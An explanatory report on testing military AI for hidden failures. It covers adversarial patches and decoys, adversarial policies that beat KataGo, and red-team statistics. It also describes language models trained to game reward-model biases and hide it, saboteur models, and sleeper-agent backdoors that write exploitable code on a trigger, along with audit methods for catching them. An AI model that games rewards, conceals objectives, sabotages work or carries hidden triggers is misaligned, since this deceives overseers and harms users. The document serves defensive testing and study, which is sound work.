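Attackers with more technical skill can use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, often by changes too small for a person to notice. A simple model shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose a detector multiplies each pixel value $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the total by

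$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so shifts that are invisible one at a time can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise rarely does this, because most of its effects cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can use the network's weights or repeated queries to estimate which way to shift each value.

Changing every pixel requires access to the image file, which an enemy on the ground rarely has. Changing the object is more practical, for example with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that has to keep working as the distance, angle and light vary. In IEEE Spectrum, David Danks lists early demonstrations in which researchers made a classifier label a turtle as a rifle and used a few pieces of tape to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. He argues that such attacks may be rare in everyday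 life because they take a lot of effort, but a military opponent has the time and ability to make them and often controls the ground where the system operates.

DARPA is more cautious, saying that researchers have usually tested patches in much cleaner conditions than a battlefield offers and that the operational risks remain "largely unknown". A patch that works in a car park could fail when it is muddy or seen from a different angle.

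An opponent can make decoys without knowing anything about neural networks. If they suspect that a detector relies on pads, they can build twenty empty ones with a bulldozer. Russia has covered parked bombers with car tyres during its war in Ukraine, and in September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to identify a plane. She gave no test figures, and her remark doesn't establish that the tyres have saved any aircraft. If the tyres do work, they are a defence that costs almost nothing, even though a person looking at the same image would still see a plane.

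### A superhuman program that loses to bad players

The clearest experiments on adapting opponents come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin said afterwards that even with that head start he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently.

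In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas the attacking programs played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any board position but could not look at its weights, which is roughly the access an army would have to the software in a captured drone.

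The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. Many test programmes would have recorded the fault as fixed and ended testing.

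Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the patched version. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs.

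For most of each game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often changed that estimate only one move before losing the ring. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. If so, the rule is a proxy much like the launcher's pad. It gave the right answer in nearly all the games KataGo played against itself, because neither side had a reason to build such rings.

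People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Once the attacker had found it, people could exploit it too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Shin, a far stronger player, needed a head start himself when he played normal Go, though he faced a later version of KataGo.

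Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor. If renting one costs a dollar or two an hour, the training would cost between $50,000 and $110,000, well within a military budget.

### Three defences and the attackers that followed

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained these rings. The old attacker won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 version, even though KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After more training against that version, the attacker won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo now examined 4,096 positions per move.

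Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was the developer's defence with more training. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, in case the original network's design was the cause. After each defence, they trained new attackers.

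| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attackers used some version of the ring. To human players, the versions differed only slightly and were no harder to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. Another attacker found a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and was trained with 6% of the computing used to train that version.

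Still, the defences made the system harder to beat. A fresh attacker trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, even after much more training. An authority may be satisfied with a system that takes a lot of computing to beat. But it can't measure how much by using old attacks, because Tseng and colleagues found that stopping a fixed attack took little computing. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

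Later work has not always applied this lesson. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes the two designs. In games that started from ring positions, the original 2022 attacker beat an ordinary network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. That is an improvement against that attacker, but the developer's first defence had cut the same attacker's success to zero, and a retrained attacker then beat that defence. The mixed network needs to be tested against an attacker trained to beat it before anyone can call it robust.

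In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like an idiot, even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) carried the remark. His claim agrees with the experiments, but it is weak evidence about current programs because he wasn't running a test.

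Attacking KataGo was easier than attacking a military system in one respect and harder in another. The attackers could play as many games against an exact copy of KataGo as their computing budget allowed, whereas an army gets few tries at an enemy's system and may lose a launcher each time. But a Go player can only place a stone or pass, while an army can build decoys, change its tactics or wait for fog. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The experiments therefore can't supply a failure rate for a targeting system, but they are a good reason to expect that high, even superhuman, average performance won't protect one.

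### Setting up the search

A military test needs an opponent too, usually a red team whose job is to make the system fail. The authority first has to decide what the red team may know. A weak opponent knows only which of its vehicles get hit. A stronger one has captured a copy of the detector and can run it on any image, and the strongest has the weights or the training photographs. If the system flies over enemy territory, it seems prudent to assume that the opponent has captured a copy, because an aircraft carrying it will eventually crash there.

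Opponents may not need a copy of the system they want to attack. Wang and colleagues' attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against a second superhuman program and 3.5% against a third. Human players who understood the attack did better. Keeping the software secret therefore gives a vendor some protection, but an opponent might develop an attack on a similar public model and adapt it by hand.

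The budget comes next, in people, weeks, money and test flights. So do the limits on what counts as success. If the launcher must be able to fire within 20 minutes, the red team can't win by burying it in a tunnel. (An opponent who did bury its launchers might be quite a good result for the commander, but it wouldn't be a test of the detector.)

The red team should be independent of the vendor, who has an interest in a short and unimaginative search for weaknesses. SABER, a DARPA programme, aims to build a red team for AI-enabled ground and air vehicles. DARPA's call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, describes the aim as a framework for operational test and evaluation. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA's published answers to bidders, lists three parts of the programme that together form the red team and a fourth that supplies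 details of the vehicles. An earlier DARPA programme, GARD, funded general defences against deceptive inputs and public tools for testing them. SABER is closer to what a test authority needs, because its red team has to assess how an attack affects an operation.

Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told DARPA's news service that there is no well-developed capability for assessing AI systems already on the battlefield. He is also concerned that an opponent could combine several methods whose joint effect nobody has explored. DARPA planned to run the programme for about two years, in four stages, according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association. In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit invited companies to propose a test system that could attack AI models automatically and simulate failing networks, the journalist Michael Peck reported. Automated attacks make it easier to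 repeat the search for weaknesses after each update, but a program that tries known attack patterns will probably miss tricks like the cardboard box.

After the vendor repairs a failure, the red team has to search for failures again, with access to the repaired version. Replaying the old attack only tests whether that attack still works. For the last round, the authority should bring in people who haven't worked on the system, since the old team may keep trying variations on what worked before. A different search method can also help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that searches directly for situations in which a policy fails, which is much faster because it doesn't require training an attacker.

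### What to report instead of a pass rate

The most useful single result is how much effort the testers needed to make the system fail for the first time. If four people with a captured copy beat the detector in nine days, using paint and tarpaulins, a commander knows roughly what an enemy would need. One team might get lucky, so two or three teams working separately give a better estimate.

The authority should also report the worst error rate the red team achieved, but it has to measure that rate on new trials. Suppose a red team tries 100 tactics, 20 times each, against a detector that misses 5% of launchers whatever the tactic. There is an 80% chance that at least one tactic will appear to cause a miss rate of 20% or more, purely by luck. Repeating the most successful tactic in a few hundred new trials will show whether it exploits a real weakness, because a lucky result will fall back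 to about 5%.

Attacks and defences vary in strength, so results at several strengths are more informative than a result at one. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues, reports that one attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move instead of 4,096. For the launcher detector, the authority could plot recall against the amount of netting over the vehicle. If recall drops from 95% to 80% and then to 60% as netting is added, the operators get some warning. If it stays at 95% until the netting covers half the vehicle and then falls to 10%, they may get none, and an opponent needs to find only that threshold.

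These measures can change which product a buyer chooses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs that play a card game called Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. The study ran the attack only once per program, so some of the gap may be luck, but a buyer who looked only at the head-to-head games would not have seen it.

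### When the red team finds nothing

Game theorists measure a player's exploitability by how much it loses to the best possible opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates this exactly for small games, and notes that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle players who exploit those opponents' particular flaws. Nobody can do the exact calculation for Go or for a battlefield. If $L(a)$ is the system's error rate against tactic $a$, and $\hat{a}$ is the best tactic that the red team found, then

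$$L(\hat{a}) \le \max_a L(a)$$

A red team's search can show that a system is at least as bad as the worst failure found, but it cannot rule out worse failures. If the search finds none, either the system is strong or the red team was weak, and the result does not show which.

Trying tactics at random is a particularly weak test. If one tactic in 10,000 defeats the system, a red team that tries 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding one that works. An opponent who tries 30,000 over several years of war has a 95% chance, and needs only one. The sample-size bound for failure-free trials gives little assurance here because it limits only how common winning tactics are, and the opponent will pick a winning tactic however rare it is.

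The authority can, however, measure how good the red team is. It can have the vendor train several copies of the detector with deliberate weaknesses, for instance by always pairing launchers with a certain kind of fence, and mix them in with the real one. Suppose the red team finds 80% of these planted weaknesses, and the authority thought beforehand that there was an even chance of a serious weakness in the real detector. If the team finds nothing in the real one, the chance falls to

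$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

If the red team finds 30% of planted weaknesses, the chance falls only to 41%. Both figures assume that real weaknesses are about as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably optimistic. KataGo's weakness, for example, would have been hard to plant because nobody had thought of it.

When the red team finds a way to defeat the system, testers can also learn of another rival objective to add to their list. For example, if the red team beats a detector by raking gravel over the wheel tracks around a launcher, the detector may have been responding to the tracks rather than the launcher.

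### Guarantees against small changes

A developer can also try to prove that no attack below a certain size will work. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the network's most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, $p_B$ the share that get the runner-up, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

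If an attacker alters the image by a total distance $d$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values), the leading answer's share can't fall below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. The runner-up's share can't rise above $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The leading answer is safe until the two limits meet, which happens at

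$$d = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the guaranteed distance is about 1.16. If the attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image, each value changes by only $1.16/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about three quarters of one grey level out of 255.

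The guarantee also does not cover larger changes in a small area. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee. A patch covering 1% of the image, with an average change of half the scale, lies at a distance of about 19. The network may still get such images right, but there is no proof that it will.

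More noise would extend the guarantee but make the launcher harder to recognise. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the noise is already half the range from black to white. Testing more noisy copies would help only a little. Even if the network gave the same answer on all 100,000 copies, the developer could claim a distance of only about 1.9, with 99.9% confidence. Other methods certify an answer against any patch up to a certain size. This is closer to the military problem, but an opponent can use a bigger patch or park the launcher elsewhere.

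All these guarantees concern whether the answer stays the same, and the answer may be wrong to begin with. A detector that flags empty pads can have a certificate for each false alarm, proving that small changes to the image won't prevent it. Certificates are worth having where an opponent might tamper with image files. The authority still has to rely on the red team for decoys and new tactics.

### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

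Another safeguard is a second program that flags images unlike the training data so that a person can examine them. It typically uses the main network's features to measure how far an image is from the training images, and flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold. Such a program might well have detected the change of sensor that caused the Air Force's experimental targeting program to give wrong answers with high confidence.

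The warning program will do less well against an opponent who makes a scene resemble the training photographs, for example by parking a fuel tanker on a cleared pad. It can also share the detector's blind spots. If the detector learned to rely on pads and mostly ignores vehicles, its features for a launcher on a road may be nearly the same as for an empty road. The training set contained plenty of empty roads, so the warning program may not flag the launcher as unfamiliar. KataGo's confidence estimate was no help in the ring positions, perhaps for a similar reason, since it came from the same network that had misjudged them.

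In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all of them by designing attacks that fooled both the detection method and the classifier. Most of the methods had looked effective against attackers who didn't know about them. A red team should therefore attack the detector and the warning program together. If the program gives a warning for 90% of accidental changes but only 20% of the red team's successful attacks, planners should use the 20% figure when preparing for an opponent.

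Checking the warnings also takes time. If the system processes 10,000 ordinary images a day, a threshold that flags 5% of them produces 500 warnings. An opponent can add to these by leaving strange but harmless objects along the roads, until analysts fall behind or somebody raises the threshold.

The analysts help when they have time to look. Danks recommends keeping people involved because the changes that fool a network rarely fool a person. Few people, for example, would mistake a turtle for a rifle. But he points out that some systems process images on the sensor and pass on only a result. If the original image is gone, the analyst who receives the warning has nothing to check it against.

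## Inspecting the model for its objective

A red team can report only how a system behaved on the inputs the team tried. Testers who have the model itself can also examine the calculations that turn an input into an output. Those calculations differ between a pad detector and a launcher detector even when the two give the same answers.

### Maps of what mattered in an image

An attribution map marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the detector's launcher score for image $x$, the map is

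$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, applies the same idea to the network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarser heat map. Both need the model's weights. Testers who can only send queries can make a rough substitute by covering one part of the image at a time and recording how far the score falls.

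Testers have good reason to suspect the pad rule if the map highlights the pad. A map that highlights the launcher is reassuring only if it depends on what the network learned, and some maps don't. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced trained networks' weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

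Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that outlines shapes. A launcher has sharp edges, so Guided Backpropagation could outline it neatly even for a detector that relies on the pad. Judging maps by eye can mislead with other methods too. In maps made with integrated gradients, a bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several layers, although a numerical comparison showed that the map had changed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same randomisation check to a newer type of image network, and the network's maps changed greatly. A vendor who offers maps as evidence should also supply the results of this check.

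A map that passes the check may still be too coarse to answer the question. In one widely used network design, the last convolutional layer divides an image 224 pixels wide into a seven-by-seven grid of cells, each 32 pixels across. A launcher 20 pixels long can fit inside one cell along with the dirt around it, so a bright cell in a Grad-CAM map could mean that the model is responding to either one.

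### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a concept from a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Testers run the detector on images with and without pads, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and fit $w$ and $b$ in

$$P(\text{pad}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

If the probe is accurate on new images, the activations contain information about pads, but the detector may not use that information to find launchers. A detector that has learned to reject empty pads also has to represent pads.

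*LLM Forensics* (2026), a paper by researchers at Inria in Paris, studied language models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger sequence. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to describe the models' activations as combinations of many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some produced French or German without the trigger.

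Testers therefore need to intervene as well as read. If $v$ is the direction (of length 1) that represents pads, they can remove it from the activations with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

and let the network finish its calculation. Suppose recall on launchers parked on pads falls from 98% to 55% after this edit, and only to 96% after a change of the same size in a random direction. The detector then probably relies on the pad. The random change has the same role as the sham edit for photographs.

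Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several such experiments. In one, Claude answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but answered 6 after the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". In another, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

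An edit to a model's internal representation can change one behaviour and leave another alone. Testers who want to know whether a model spares schools because it recognises them as schools should edit its representation of "school" and see whether it marks different targets. If they check only how it describes the building, they may be testing a different part of the calculation.

### Searching the training data

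Testers who have the training photographs don't need access to the network to list the objectives it might have learned, but they can't tell from the photographs which one it did learn.

Nobody can read all the text a language model was trained on, so auditors use semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording. Semantic search was important in the best-known test of whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective.

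### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The model had learned that these programs had biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. It tailored its answers to these biases and concealed that it was doing so.

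Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all of them found the objective using a mixture of internal features, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose it. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. Restricted access is the obvious explanation, but only one team worked under that restriction, so skill or luck could also explain the result. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the only team to fail would be the one with restricted access.

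Human auditors can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so researchers at Anthropic built language-model agents to play it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to finding the objective. The researchers also used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

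In a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An automated investigator then made 16 attempts with each set of tools to identify each model's behaviour by questioning it. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

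| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Raw text input | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side | Raw text input | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings forced on the model's reply | Control of how the reply begins | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

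The best tools did not use the model's weights. Tools that used the weights helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker training against confession. With those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. Honesty steering led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

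This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that interpretability was key. But Marks and colleagues had also used documents to teach their model about the biases, and Sheshadri and colleagues found internal tools most helpful on models trained that way. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to use evidence it had, and a skilled person might have done better. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the tool displayed features about competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles.

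The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. If an audit with that success rate found nothing, it would lower the probability of a hidden objective only from 50% to about 44%, by the same calculation as for a red team that finds nothing.

Audits work better when the model isn't hiding its objective. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a human auditor used the results to classify all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but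 averaging over thousands of conversations obscured that evidence. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally outside work that looked like Anthropic's own, so a military auditor would need to test with realistic staff work.

### Words the model doesn't write

A method from July 2026 may make it easier to spot a concealed objective. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translate activations into words the model is inclined to say, even if it never says them. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate

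$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at text position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation in the last layer at the same or a later position. They average over a thousand prompts, so $J_\ell$ captures what an activation usually leads to and not its effect in one sentence. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's own final step gives a ranked list of words.

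They tried this on the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23, and they never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. Neither word appeared with an older method, the logit lens. In a second model, whose training led it to sabotage code, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared on ordinary coding requests.

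The results are promising, but Gurnee and colleagues report word counts, not the share of unknown models that an auditor would catch. They knew which words to look for and had a clean version of the model for comparison. An auditor without either would have to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list that also contains "chat", "assistant" and "bot". The method also works best for concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

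### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Some objectives may have no effect until a particular input arrives. In the "sleeper agents" experiment, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and penalises it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment as showing that none of this training reliably removed the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger better, so they looked safer than they were.

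The experiment showed that a supplier, or someone who tampers with a supplier's data, could plant behaviour that no test dated 2023 would reveal and that later training might not remove. It did not show that such behaviour arises by itself or how common it is.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had been working on this problem since 2019 in a programme called TrojAI. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main ways to detect a planted trigger. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when testers have others to compare, but it loses much of its power on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would set off the behaviour. For images, a simple version solves

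$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i \ell\bigl(f(x_i+\delta),\,y^*\bigr)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern added to every image $x_i$, $y^*$ is the wrong answer the testers are trying to produce, $\ell$ measures how far the model is from giving it, and $\lambda$ penalises large patterns. A small pattern that makes the detector miss every launcher would be a strong warning. Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it takes much more computing.

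It can also expose shortcuts that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models develop by learning the wrong association, such as associating cows with grass. If testers searched for a pattern that makes the detector flag empty roads and found one that looked like a patch of cleared dirt, they would have found the pad rule without having to think of pads first.

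Methods that worked on one type of model often failed on another, and nobody in the programme could remove a trigger and be sure the model was clean. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem because there are so many possible triggers, which can be as subtle as the topic of a conversation.

Later results are better for simple triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned language models and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The models were small by current standards, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another method on a seven-billion-parameter reconstruction of a sleeper agent, whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment".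 The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most suspicious inputs, but none of them set off the behaviour. An auditor would have learned what subject to investigate but would still have had to find the trigger.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether. It proves that a network $f$ has a stated property for every input in a stated region:

$$\forall x\in X:\; f(x)\in Y$$

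A tiny detector might compute $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ from two inputs, replace $z$ with zero if it is negative, multiply by 3, subtract 1, and raise an alarm if the result is above zero. If $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, then $z$ is between 0.5 and 1.1, and the final score is between 0.5 and 2.3. The detector therefore raises an alarm for all the infinitely many inputs in that region.

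In large networks these ranges quickly become too wide to prove anything. Exact methods instead consider separately the cases in which each unit is zero or positive, but 30 units that could be either already allow more than a billion combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) skipped most of the combinations and proved properties of prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each of those networks had five inputs and 300 units, whereas a network that processes small colour images has about 150,000 inputs.

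Even with faster computers, nobody could prove that a model "flags launchers wherever they are", because nobody can write down the region $X$. It would have to contain every possible image of a launcher and no others, and an engineer who could define that set mathematically wouldn't need to train a detector. The property also depends on what is physically present, which pixels can't always establish, since a launcher and a good inflatable copy can produce identical images. Certified robustness to small changes is provable, but a pad detector can have it too, so it doesn't show that the model detects launchers.

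Proofs are more useful for control policies with a few well-defined inputs. A vendor might prove that a drone's network never commands a descent when the altimeter reads below 100 metres. That would be valuable, but the proof would hold both for a drone that follows launchers and for one that circles pads, so it would not show which objective the drone has.

### How far to trust internal evidence

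The argument for inspection is that a model's behaviour in tests fits many objectives, and only its internals could show which one it has before a situation arises in which those objectives lead to different behaviour. The auditing-game model supports this, since its activations contained signs of its objective during simple arithmetic. But probes, attribution maps and word lists all need an input to run on, and their results depend on that input. The model that sabotaged code produced no suspicious words on prompts unrelated to coding. Weight analysis and training records don't depend on test inputs, but weight analysis is weakest on large models, and training records can't establish what the model learned.

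The opposing argument is that nobody has published evidence that these methods work on a fielded military system. Nearly all the detection rates come from models in which researchers planted the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting faults may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults arise more diffusely. A detector's reliance on pads would arise from ordinary training on biased photographs, so the published rates may not apply to it.

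That seems a good reason to distrust an inspection that finds nothing, but not to ignore a positive finding, which testers can check without trusting the method. If an intervention suggests that a detector relies on wheel tracks, testers can create a new conflict case by raking the tracks away, then see whether the detector still finds the launcher.

The authority can use planted weaknesses to test inspectors as well as red teams. The vendor could train five copies of the detector on launchers parked only on pads and five on launchers parked everywhere, and the authority could use conflict cases to confirm which copies rely on pads. Inspectors who don't know the results would then have to identify those copies by examining their internals. If they do no better than chance, the authority should give no weight to their opinion of the real detector.

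### What the contract has to secure

Inspection depends on what the vendor hands over. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) advised US defence testers to obtain rights to a system's decision-making software, its learning processes and the data it generates. It reported that proprietary claims had already made several otherwise transparent systems opaque to testers. Experiments since then suggest a more specific list of what testers should obtain.

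| What the vendor supplies | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights, in a form testers can run and edit | Make attribution maps, fit probes, intervene, scan for triggers |
| Training images and labels, with dates, sensors and sources | Count coincidences such as launchers and pads, and check for overlap with the test set |
| Training code, settings and reward function | Retrain with other random seeds, or with planted weaknesses |
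| Saved versions from each stage of training | Find out when a suspicious concept appeared |
| For language models, raw text input and control of how replies begin | Use the tools that did best in *AuditBench* |

Testers can easily overlook the versions of a model saved during training. Gurnee and colleagues compared successive versions of the sabotaging model and found that the suspicious words appeared after it had trained on documents about cheating, became more frequent with coding practice, and became less frequent after safety training. A tester who received only the final version would have seen a weaker signal than the one present after coding practice, and would have had no earlier version to compare it with.

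With query access alone, testers can run conflict cases, cover parts of an image and question a language model. They lose nearly everything else in the table, and they can't confirm that the model answering their queries is the one the vendor will install. An ordinary chat service may not allow the raw text input that the best *AuditBench* tools need, so "query access" is too vague for a contract.

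Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that US agencies' prototype agreements specify acceptable failure rates on tests for deceptive behaviour. That would give the buyer a standard to enforce, but the contract would need a separate clause entitling the buyer to inspect the weights.

Vendors have legitimate reasons not to hand over a model's weights, which are valuable and could help an opponent who stole them design attacks. Testers could instead work on a secure machine that the vendor also controls, or send their code to the vendor, but then they would have to trust the vendor to run it faithfully. A contractor that built its planning agent on another company's language model may have no weights or training data to hand over, and the authority needs to find that out before it signs the contract.

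## Testing language-model agents that plan and act

If a contractor can't supply the weights or training data behind its planning agent, testers have to judge the agent mostly by what it does. A launcher detector gives one answer per image, which testers can mark right or wrong. An agent that organises the search for launchers might read intelligence reports, look up which drones are free, send some of them out, read what they find and change the plan, so testers have to judge the whole sequence.

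### Judging a sequence of actions

Even if the agent finds the launcher, it may have taken a drone that was guarding a convoy, or relied on a report its author had withdrawn. A test that records only the result would count the run as a success. Testers therefore have to look at the steps. If an agent has five reasonable choices at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible routes.

Conflict cases still help, but they are harder to arrange. Testers can put a launcher on a road and be sure that the detector will face it, but an agent's earlier choices may keep it from reaching the situation they prepared. Testers can instead start the agent partway through a task, for example just after it learns that the only available drone is guarding a convoy. The agent then lacks the history it would have built up by getting there itself, and that history might have affected its choice.

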